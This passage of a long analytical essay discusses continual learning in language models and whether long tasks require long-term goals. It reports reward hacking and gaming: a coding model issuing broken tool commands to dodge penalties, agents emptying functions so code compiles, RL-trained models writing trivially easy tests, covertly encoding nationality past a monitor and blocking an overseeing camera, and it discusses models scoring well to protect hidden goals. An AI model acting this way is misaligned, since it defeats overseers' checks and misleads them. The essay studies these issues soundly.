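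He concedes that in-context learning can imitate a small number of updates. An LLM can also imitate someone who has just spent a month on introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training text covers the subject. He doubts that it can imitate the years of learning someone goes through while building a field that nobody has written about. He expects that someone will eventually invent a system that learns in his sense, and he does not conclude that LLMs are stupid or that AI will stall.

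A transformer that writes enough intermediate text can in theory simulate any computer, and therefore any learning algorithm. But this can require an impractical amount of text. Writing out a network with a million weights would take about a million tokens, at one token per weight, and rewriting them after each of a million updates would take a trillion. Byrnes accepts that the simulation is possible in theory but dismisses it as unrealistic, which seems fair.

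An agent with tools can use less compute by writing a program that trains a second network. The wholesaler's agent could train a small model on ten years of payment records and use it to predict which customers will pay late, without changing its own weights. This gives the agent better predictions where there is plenty of data, but it doesn't give the LLM new concepts to think with.

Some researchers have tried to do what Byrnes considers impractical, by training transformers on the histories of other learning programs. One of his critics cited a study in which the transformer's scores rose faster than those of the program it was trained on. Byrnes answered that someone who watches a friend find a monster's weak point in a video game will also beat the monster sooner, without having learned how to learn. A proper test would use training data only from before the original program had mastered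 the game, and see whether the transformer overtook it. The critic agreed that the study's graph didn't show this, but pointed to another system, OmniRL, which trained on computer-generated tasks and then adapted to quite different ones. OmniRL does no better than decent programs trained for each task, but it is some evidence that frozen weights can hold a general way of learning simple tasks, though this is still far less than what a person learns over a career.

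### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, from a body of text and train an LLM on the rest from scratch. They then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and ask it difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. He strongly predicts that the model would fail, because almost every sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model has only one forward pass to make sense of them before it must write its next token.

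A critic replied that the model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. It can work out part of an idea in its later layers and write an explanation, which the early layers process on the next pass. The model also stores activations for each token it has read, and the critic thought these could play much the same role as updated weights because later passes can use them.

Byrnes answered that the model's own writing just adds more text to the textbook. The model still reads the whole text "with fresh eyes" on each new pass, and nobody can follow an explanation of eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) without first understanding matrix multiplication. He thinks no text, however well written, could get an LLM through all those steps in a single pass. A human student differs because her brain changes as she reads. If she sent her finished notes back to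 herself as a beginner, she would still need weeks of study.

The critic accepted that today's models are bad at this but thought that a good enough text might exist for a near-future model. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several versions and notice when one isn't working. This might be very inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. The critic also replied that most research doesn't require so many new concepts. AI research, for instance, already has well-developed ideas from statistics and computer science, and many of the remaining improvements need few new ideas beyond those.

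The second reply limits the practical importance of Byrnes's argument more than the first, and he partly agrees with it. Asked about software tasks that take people eight hours, he said that someone who had read code day and night for a century could do them just by recombining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent has never heard of this supplier, but it knows what suppliers, invoices and duplicate bills are, so it needs only one sentence about the double billing. If Byrnes is right, frozen weights would be a much greater obstacle to founding new sciences than to keeping accounts.

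### What researchers have tested

Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. He relied on indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars companies spend on training data each year, and reports from people doing very original work that LLMs fall back on familiar ideas. Both observations fit his theory, but they have other explanations. Companies would buy data that improves this year's product even if models could also learn from context, and a model may fall back on familiar ideas because its training rewarded conventional answers.

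Researchers could run a similar experiment with Talkie, a language model trained only on old text. They could put modern textbooks in one copy's context, train another copy on the same books, and test both on the same new problems. Some predict that the trained copy would do much better. A failure by the first copy would be hard to interpret, though. There is much less old text than new, so a model trained only on old text is likely to be weaker than current models in general, including at learning from context.

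Researchers have run such tests with languages. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a grammar book and a dictionary in its context, learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Fewer than 200 people in New Guinea speak Kalamang, so the model's training data contained almost none of the language. A grammar book explains unfamiliar things in terms of one another, which counts somewhat against Byrnes. But the model already had concepts such as verbs and fish, so it had to learn new words and rules more than new concepts.

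Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, made the task harder by giving smaller models two unfamiliar languages, Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other. In-context learning worked for either language alone but did much worse when the models had to learn both. A method that moved what the model had read into longer-lasting weights kept most of the gains. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, did even worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages, so whether changing the weights helps with this kind of learning depends on the method.

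### Why changing the weights is difficult

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on a new task changes them in whatever way reduces the error on that task. After one small step of training, the error on an old task changes by about

−η × (∇*L*old · ∇*L*new)

where η is the size of the step. Each gradient, ∇*L*, is a list that gives the effect of every weight on the error in one task. If both tasks call for the same changes, the product of the two lists is positive and the old task improves as well. If they call for opposite changes, the old task gets worse. Training a model on one firm's practice of booking discounts as an expense, for example, might weaken its habit of deducting them from sales, which is right for other firms.

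Training can damage even the skill it is supposed to teach. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, on medical questions whose sample answers left out the reasoning. The model's answers became 29% shorter, and its accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. It had apparently copied the short style of the examples and lost some of the reasoning it needed.

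Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that his field worried too much about forgetting. For years, researchers trained small networks on long series of tasks and looked for ways to protect old knowledge, such as replaying earlier examples or restricting changes to important weights. Later work found that networks often keep much of what they seem to have forgotten. The damage is worst in the layers that produce the output, and retraining those layers can restore the old skill. Large networks also forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. Training on broad data beforehand reduces forgetting further.

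Lampinen's best evidence is how companies make LLMs. They train a model on general text, then on selected examples, then by reinforcement learning, and these stages differ greatly. If each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before, nobody could build an LLM this way. This is a good argument that neural networks aren't bound to forget. However, developers choose the mixture of data at every stage and can discard a version that turns out badly. Nobody would do either for a model that retrained itself every night in the wholesaler's office.

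Lampinen sees the larger gap in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another quickly, and may then understand the old ones better. LLMs have trained on far more tasks than any mathematician, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as one might expect. He adds that this doesn't make continual learning necessary for any particular goal, since a model that learns a field inefficiently may still discover something in it.

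A model that learns on the job must also decide what to learn from, because most of the information it encounters isn't worth remembering and some of it is wrong. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik addressed this problem by proposing an architecture that combines learning from observation with learning from action, and adds a third system to control when to use each. Today, developers make most of these choices for the model. The proposal describes what such a system would need, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

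Even with the right experiences, a model may not get a clear signal of whether it succeeded. If the owner says nothing about a report, she may be satisfied or may not have read it. If she extends credit to a customer who then pays, the decision may have been good or merely lucky.

Separate weights for each customer are expensive too, as Patel calculated. A partial solution is a LoRA adapter, a small addition to a network whose main weights stay frozen. If *W* is a layer's table of weights, the adapter replaces it with

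*W*′ = *W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they contain 65,536 between them, or 1/256 as many. A provider could therefore run one large model for everyone and keep a small adapter for each firm.

### Putting documents into the weights

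Making an adapter normally takes a separate round of training for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one network to generate adapters for an LLM. During training, the LLM answers questions with a document in its context. The network generates an adapter from the document, and the LLM answers the same questions with the adapter but without the document. Training adjusts the network to make the two sets of answers as similar as possible. The trained network can then turn a new document into an adapter in less than a second.

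On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the LLM with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in view. On a test that requires combining facts from long documents, it reached about 86%. Ordinary training on 25 practice questions per document reached 75% and took almost eight minutes. Reading a text of 128,000 tokens took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while using an adapter took less than 50 megabytes.

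The LLM in these tests had only about 2 billion weights. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the idea to a model with 284 billion. With an adapter and only the correct preceding text in its context, that model predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in unfamiliar documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures how well the model can recite a document, and the paper presents the system as a basis for further work. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better answers than earlier adapter-writing networks produced, but worse ones than the same model gives with the full text in its context.

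These methods currently save computation but lose some accuracy. They suit a firm that asks thousands of questions about one manual, though reading the manual is simpler for an occasional question. One of Byrnes's readers offered Doc-to-LoRA as a counterexample to his argument, and Byrnes replied that it wasn't learning in his sense. The tests support him so far, since they mostly measure whether a model can find and combine facts from a text and don't show whether it can build on ideas it couldn't understand before.

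### Learning from examples

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, self-distillation fine-tuning, starts from the fact that a model often does better with an example in its context. In a test of choosing the right software tool, the model Qwen2.5-7B got 42% right unaided and 100% when it could also see an expert's answer to the same request. The method tries to move that improvement into the weights:

1. The model attempts a task without help.
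2. A second copy sees the same task together with an expert's answer, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the first copy's attempt.
3. Training adjusts the first copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to those of the second.

In its basic form, training reduces the average, over the model's own attempts, of

log P(attempt | task) − log P(attempt | task, expert's answer)

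Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate an expert's wording, which may be very different from its own. With this method, the model corrects its own attempts, so its weights don't have to change as much and it forgets less. The method raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% on the medical questions that had harmed Olmo's reasoning when used for training.

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. They asked it two kinds of question. Direct questions covered facts in the articles, such as which regions an earthquake had affected. Indirect questions depended on the same facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

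| How the model got the information | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as giving the model the right article in its context. In practice, a search would sometimes return the wrong article, so self-distillation might do better than search in a fairer comparison. The second row shows how badly the obvious method, training on the text itself, can work. A firm that trained a model on its files this way could find that the model had learned very little from them.

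In another experiment, the model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medical cases, one after another. It kept each skill with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost earlier skills as soon as it began training on the next. Three skills are far fewer than a person learns over a working life, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that the model still forgets some general abilities. The method also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. *iSDFT* (2026) criticises the method for always moving the model all the way towards the second copy's answers, which favours new learning over stability, and proposes a version that can stop partway.

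Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but four percentage points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Larger models are better at using examples in their context, so they teach themselves better. This also suggests that if an LLM can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context, its second copy can't teach it to the first. Byrnes agrees that a self-distillation loop would count as a real learning algorithm, but predicts that LLMs could not use one to invent useful concepts and absorb them without outside help. Someone who disagrees could answer that each round only needs to add a little, because the next round starts from better weights. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it covered three skills and relied on expert answers.

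### Separate places for new knowledge

Other methods reduce forgetting by restricting which weights can change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses networks with many memory slots, only a few of which are active for any input. Training changes only the slots that are often active for the new material but rarely for other text. On questions about facts, this method balanced learning and forgetting better than full fine-tuning or LoRA.

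*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such slots to already trained models. The models learned quickly and forgot little. With full fine-tuning, they learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly test factual knowledge, which a search can often supply, so it is still unclear how well the method would store a skill.

Google's Nested Learning adds blocks of weights to a network that update at different speeds. They all change more slowly than the context but, unlike ordinary weights, are not frozen. One block might update every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and another every million, so that a passing detail affects only the fastest. Behrouz and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Nested Learning, say that this delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because the new knowledge still has to fit into the same space.

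They therefore add a "sleep" phase, during which the model takes in little or no new material. First, it activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. Then it "dreams" by generating its own practice material and training on it. The model correctly answered 48.9% of questions about a passage it had read but could no longer see, up from 31.9% before reading. After it had read 200 passages, it got 46.2% right. Without dreaming, these scores fell to about 36%, so most of the improvement came from the practice material. SEAL, an earlier method that also generates its own training data, scored only two or three points lower than the full system.

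Google Research's *The sleep framework* brought this work to a wider audience on 27 October 2026, although a version of the paper had been public since September 2025. The results are encouraging for small models, but the system still gets more than half of the questions about what it has read wrong, so it isn't ready to replace stored records. The practice material suggests an answer to the saxophone analogy, since the model can keep practising after the lesson ends, but a model that invents its own exercises still needs some way to tell whether it has done them well.

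### One learner or many

With any of these methods, each running copy could learn separately. Developers can instead pool the experience of all the copies, as in Drexler's example of a fleet of cars. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a company trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and releases it.

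The software company Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on data from real users and can produce a new version every five hours. It prefers real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. According to daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of Composer 1.5's edits as a result, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response. These are Cursor's own measurements, and the improvements in quality are small, but they may not need to be large if the company can repeat the process several times a day.

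The same account describes what happens when the success signal is imperfect. Composer learned to issue broken commands to its tools when that let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions to put off edits that might displease the user. A bookkeeping model that lost points whenever the owner corrected an entry might similarly learn to leave difficult entries for her.

Composer improves from experience, but everyone gets the same new weights, so no copy adapts to a particular programmer this way. If training needs *k* examples to teach the model something, and *N* firms each produce one example a month, the developer has enough after *k*/*N* months. The table uses an assumed value of 1,000 for *k*.

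| What the agent has to learn | Firms that share the lesson | Time to collect 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| How to spot a duplicate invoice | 10,000 | 3 days |
| The faults of a little-used accounting program | 50 | 20 months |
| How one customer behaves when he is short of cash | 1 | 83 years |

Pooled retraining would work well for the first row, and for any job that many people do in much the same way and whose results appear quickly. Coding, preparing tax returns and answering questions about a popular product are likely examples. Pooled retraining would be too slow for the second row if the program's makers fixed its faults within a year. Methods that learn from fewer examples would help, since at *k* = 100 the same lesson would take two months to learn.

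Privacy limits the pooling of records even where pooling would otherwise be worthwhile. The wholesaler would not want her customers' credit terms in weights that her competitors also use, and she may refuse to share her records at all. Her own adapter or a file of notes could avoid this problem. For most of what her bookkeeper knows, the notes would be cheaper and easier to correct.

That leaves knowledge that is specific to one firm and that the person who has it cannot put into words. The bookkeeper may be able to tell from a customer's voice that he is about to miss a payment, but not be able to explain how. An adapter might learn this from recordings of his calls and the bookkeeper's judgements about them. But self-distillation needs expert answers to learn from, so the firm would have to employ someone with her skill long enough to supply them.

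## Do long tasks require long-term goals?

How long a task takes, how far ahead the worker has to predict, and how far ahead the worker's goals reach are three different things. People easily assume that anyone who does long, difficult work must have long-term goals, like the bookkeeper who chases late payers with the spring loan in mind and cares how the firm does next year.

### Three horizons

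| Work | Time it takes | How far ahead the worker must predict | Latest outcome the worker has to care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actuary estimates what a pension scheme will cost | An afternoon | 60 years | The accuracy of her report |
| A clerk copies a paper archive onto a computer | A year | A few minutes | The page in front of him |
| A founder builds up a firm to leave to her children | 30 years | Decades | The firm's fortunes after her death |

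The actuary and the clerk may care about much more than this, but their work doesn't require them to. Only the last column concerns long-term goals.

Suppose the wholesaler wants to buy six refrigerated vans within six months, for no more than £300,000. Somebody has to write a specification, invite and compare offers, negotiate, sign a contract and test the vans on delivery. Vans last about ten years, so comparing the offers means predicting repair and fuel bills for about a decade after the project ends.

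A developer could train an agent for this work in two ways. In the first, the agent carries out a whole project, probably a simulated one, and gets a single score at the end for the price, the delivery date and whether the vans passed their test. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever raised its score, including moves in the first month that help in the sixth. Some of these are what any buyer would want, such as inviting an extra offer in case a supplier drops out. Others exploit the scoring, as when an agent that writes the acceptance test in the first month makes it very easy to pass.

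In the second way, an experienced buyer scores each step as soon as the agent has taken it, according to how useful it looks for the rest of the project. The agent gets its credit for the specification immediately, and later events don't change it. The agent still has to consider repair bills over the next ten years, because the buyer won't approve a specification that ignores them. But its training rewards nothing later than the next approval. If this agent buys vans as well as the first one does, a six-month project doesn't require an agent that cares about the end of the project, let alone anything after it.

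### Obstacles and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known argument that long tasks require something like wanting. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he starts from the fact that plans go wrong. An agent trying to buy refrigerated vans might lose its supplier to bankruptcy in month four, or be offered a bargain on vans without refrigeration. To get the right vans reliably, it must keep returning to that target and find a way around each obstacle, instead of switching to a new target.

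Soares writes about wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. He says we might describe a blender as wanting to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, though nobody would say this of an ordinary blender. He thinks that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact, and that an AI that was much better at long tasks but wanted nothing would be a contradiction, or at least very surprising.

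He also claims, with less argument, that an AI that wants something might not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want food, warmth and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control.

Rich Sutton, who holds a related view, told Patel in 2025 that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. In reinforcement learning, the goal is to maximise a reward, which an agent can earn by winning a single game of chess, so his definition doesn't require a distant goal. His belief that an agent should never stop learning brings him closer to requiring one, because there may then be no final episode at which the goal ends.

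Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to Soares's claim in the Alignment Forum discussion of the post. A system that is good at finding the best action for getting X may be just as good at finding the best action for getting Y. The wholesaler could ask the same model to buy vans today and sell them tomorrow. If she can change what it pursues by changing the prompt, it doesn't want vans in the sense that matters for most arguments about AI risk, which depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument seemed persuasive mostly because it switched between these two senses of "want".

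A commenter who sided with Soares quoted an earlier reply of his to argue that nobody can write out a complete plan for a complicated project, just as no chess program can list all its moves before the game starts, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Another commenter answered that the user can ask for the best action again each time something happens. He described an AI that works towards a six-month objective while a person rates each hour of its work by how well it seems to serve that objective. He expected such an AI to want the rater's approval, or something else short-term, more than the result six months later. He accepted that it might perform worse, but thought it unclear how much worse.

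His scheme would also produce more training data. At 40 hours a week, a six-month project would yield about 1,040 ratings, whereas scoring only the result would yield one.

Soares's argument has held up well as a claim about behaviour within a task. For example, the copies of Claude that emptied faulty functions to make Sumner's Bun code compile achieved their goal in a way he didn't want. Some early evidence also links persistence and adaptability to success. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of such qualities. Agents' scores on one test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. However, stronger models do better at nearly everything, so we can't tell from this correlation whether adaptability caused the success.

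### From the end of the task to the years after it

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes goals within an episode from goals beyond it. An episode lasts six months for the first procurement agent and a single step for the second, so it needn't match what a user would regard as one session. Getting six working vans by June is a within-episode goal for the first agent. Making the firm prosper over the next decade is a beyond-episode goal for both.

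Soares's argument shows at most that the agent needs a within-episode goal. The obstacles all arise between the start of the project and the delivery, so the agent has to keep the same target until then. A supplier's bankruptcy in month four gives it no reason to have any target in month seven, after the delivery. The argument needs a further premise to show that the agent must have long-term goals.

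Developers could give an agent a long-term goal by making training episodes longer. If they score it on the firm's profits over five years, a five-year goal falls within the episode and Soares's argument applies to it directly. This kind of training is difficult, though. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of learning anything from the final score falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a simulated purchase had a 10% chance of collapsing each week, only about 6% of attempts would reach the end of 26 weeks. Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, and developers have since made it work on long computer tasks. But a coding agent can go back to an earlier version and try again, which nobody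 can do with five years of a real business.

Training might also produce a goal with no end date. During training, an agent that wants vans that pass the test in June would act and score much the same as one that wants this firm to have the best possible vans, but the second agent would still have something to pursue in July. This is the most natural extension of Soares's argument, because it combines the need for a target with his point that the target may not be the intended one. But effort spent preparing for July takes time from the scored work, so training would push at least weakly against the longer goal.

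Barak and Edelman argue that training on short-term results won't consistently produce a particular long-term goal unless the goal is connected to those results. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of their essay proposed a connection that would hold for almost any long-term goal. If a model already has such a goal and realises that training will change the goal if the model scores badly, it can protect the goal by scoring well. On this view, a very wide range of long-term goals would lead to good scores, compared with only a narrow range of short-term goals.

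This argument better explains why training might fail to remove a long-term goal than how the model acquired one. It also assumes that the model understands it is in training. Even if most goals that lead to good scores are long-term, training may be more likely to produce one of the few short-term ones, for instance because they are simpler to learn. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training on short episodes might produce long-term goals by accident. They expect that problem to be easier than controlling an AI that developers built to care about the long term.

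The theorem about rational agents might seem to close the gap, since it says that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if to maximise some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that it doesn't. For any system whatever, we can define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

*u*(history) = 1 if the system always does in it what it would in fact do, and 0 otherwise

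The system maximises this function perfectly, even if it is a robot that only twitches. Consistency therefore doesn't imply that a system pursues outcomes at all, let alone, as Drexler noted, outcomes years away.

A defender of the theorem could reply that inconsistent preferences cost an agent money. A buyer that prefers van A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the van it started with. Training would probably remove that habit by making the agent's choices within the project consistent, but an agent that cares only about approvals can also be completely consistent.

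### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman's main argument is about competition. They accept that somebody may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but doubt that it would have a great advantage over people who use AI with only short-term goals.

They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as with software or the design of a bridge. A bridge has to stand for a century, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. By this standard, the van purchase is mostly short-term despite its length, although tests on delivery day can't show how the vans will run in year nine.

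They imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive whose engineers and advisers are AIs. An AI adviser has to explain how each decision will improve something people can measure, such as how selling at a loss will increase market share. The other firm has an AI chief executive, which follows a strategy that nobody can justify briefly and that works only if the firm sticks to it. Similarly, the only explanation for sacrificing a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies.

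Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the world is too chaotic. In weather forecasting, heavy computation helps most with forecasts of days to weeks. Beyond that, the best models do hardly better than simple averages. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence is most valuable over intermediate time horizons, and AI will outperform human engineers by more than it outperforms human chief executives.

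Barak and Edelman support this with results from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if long-range leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

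That is weak evidence about AI, because all these groups fall within a narrow range of human ability and an AI might differ from them far more than they differ from each other. The scores may also reflect how boards choose executives more than what makes a firm succeed. Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that firms paying so much would be unlikely to keep overlooking better candidates. A commenter on their blog disputed the examples, arguing that mathematicians pursue programmes that last for decades while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter.

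Long-term success may not require long-range plans. If better decisions add 1% to a firm's size every quarter, the firm will be about 49% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and an adviser that never looks more than a quarter ahead could supply those decisions. This supports Barak and Edelman's argument. But stronger models have tended to earn more in the simulated year of Vending-Bench, so extra intelligence does seem to help over a year in a world that simple.

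Barak and Edelman give good reasons to think that most AI work doesn't need long-term goals. But as in Drexler's model of AI services, a person still has to decide whether the market share is worth three years of losses.

### Training on approval

Barak and Edelman also describe an AI software developer that writes the tests for its own later work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score for it and collect high scores later. They predicted that it wouldn't do this if its training rewarded each task separately. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind.

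At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and the sum runs to the end of the episode. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99 per day, a reward six months away counts for about 16% of its value, and one ten years away for practically nothing. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action with the highest value of

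*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must not base the estimate on what actually happens afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

| Setting | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
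| A model writes tests for a program and then the program | Correct but very easy tests, and programs that failed better tests | Lower scores in training, but better programs |
| A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten version | Rewritten versions that secretly conveyed the nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
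| An agent in a simple grid should push one block into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the episode | An agent that blocked the camera's view and scored twice | An agent that pushed in one block |

The coding experiment resembles the case of the procurement agent that writes its own acceptance test. The reward for writing tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they included difficult cases. Under ordinary training, easy tests led to more reward at the next step, when the model had to pass them, while MONA gave no extra reward for them. To give the model something to learn, the researchers first told it that it was a bad programmer, which they acknowledge may have subtly affected the training.

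In the loan test, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more kindly than an English applicant's identical ones. With MONA, the model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, so in this test it lost only the part of the score that came from cheating.

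The performance loss could be greater in real work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with perfect approvals would do as well as possible, and that approvals that correctly value an expert's way of working would make the agent at least as good as the expert. But MONA can't teach a strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merit. They give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in a 2016 game first looked like a mistake to top players. A procurement agent trained on results might similarly find a way to time its orders that saves money for reasons no buyer understands. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly because of this performance loss.

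The method also limits what the overseer may learn from. When the researchers let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its result as the overseer's approval, the cheating returned. The wholesaler's expert could therefore draw on her own past purchases when scoring a specification, but not on how this agent's vans turned out.

These experiments show that a model can do a sequence of steps well even though its training rewarded each step separately. But both tests with language models had only two steps, far fewer than six months of procurement would involve. A fourth test, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning cheaply, but the agents never did so consistently.

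The experiments also don't show whether either kind of training changes a model's long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues measured behaviour, and they warn that MONA only removes a reason to cheat over several steps. A model might still cheat this way because of a "character" it acquired in other training.

### Keeping a goal for the length of a task

An agent must keep its goal until the task is done, even if the goal ends with the task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well agents keep the goals people give them. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. It then received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no explicit instruction to switch goals.

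The researchers compared the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks that suited its goal with the share it had invested that way when nobody pressed it:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. They counted negative values as zero.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits. Drift fell sharply when the researchers added a reminder that this was the agent's only goal. Emails that appealed to helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, had more effect than blunt demands. Some of what the researchers call drift may be reasonable, since the emails came from the fund's own staff and stakeholders, and a human manager might also listen to them.

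In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions, with the stronger instructions in place throughout. GPT-4o mini still drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones in the hardest conditions. Its longest runs included 64 quarterly rounds of profit-seeking, so it kept its original goal through 16 simulated years. Those years took up only a little over 90,000 tokens, so a task that spans many simulated years can still be short for a model.

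An agent that keeps pursuing profit after it should have stopped may be copying its earlier behaviour rather than following a goal it has adopted. Arike and colleagues tested this simpler explanation by replacing the agent's actions in the first phase with meaningless sentences, which could not have made profit its goal. Agents still performed worse when the context contained more of these sentences, and those that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence for copying is only suggestive. When the researchers instead filled the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause.

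The results support Soares's view that an agent has to keep pursuing a target to do a long task well. But a prompt supplied the target, which lasted only as long as the simulation. Arike and colleagues did not test goals that a model acquires in training. They also advise against using their set-up to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that uses their code, concludes that pressure from the context can still undermine agents' goals.

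### Longer runs and longer episodes

With current models, a longer run can be useful without a more distant goal. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks that involved optimising the software used to train and run AI models. Each model tried each task in one run of 12 or 24 hours, in two runs of half that length, and in four runs of a quarter of that length. The short runs were independent, and only the best of them counted. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three. In four of the twelve comparisons, the short runs were ahead when their time was up, but the long run later overtook them.

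The goal was the same for runs of every length, to improve the software before time ran out. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about the value of working for longer, but none about the value of caring about what happens later. Much of the progress came early. Among runs that ended with a positive score, 64% of those on whole systems and 93% of those on single modules had reached nine-tenths of their final performance by the halfway point.

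A test of whether long episodes produce long-term goals would have to vary episode length in training. Developers could train copies of one model on similar purchases, scoring some copies after each step, some at the end of each week and some only on delivery. They could then give every copy the same new purchase and a chance to give up part of its score for something that would matter only after the final score, such as leaving instructions that would influence later purchases. A single copy might do this merely because it had read about conscientious buyers. But all the copies would have read the same text, so if those trained on longer episodes did it more often, episode length would be the likely cause.

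## Will developers build these capacities in anyway, and which catastrophic risks depend on them?

An AI may be able to close the wholesaler's books without remembering her or caring about next year, but a company may still build it to do both if that helps sell the product. The requirements of the work are therefore a poor guide to what future systems will be like. Some dangers depend on whether companies build the disputed capacities, but others exist even if AI never gains them.

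### Why tools tend to become agents

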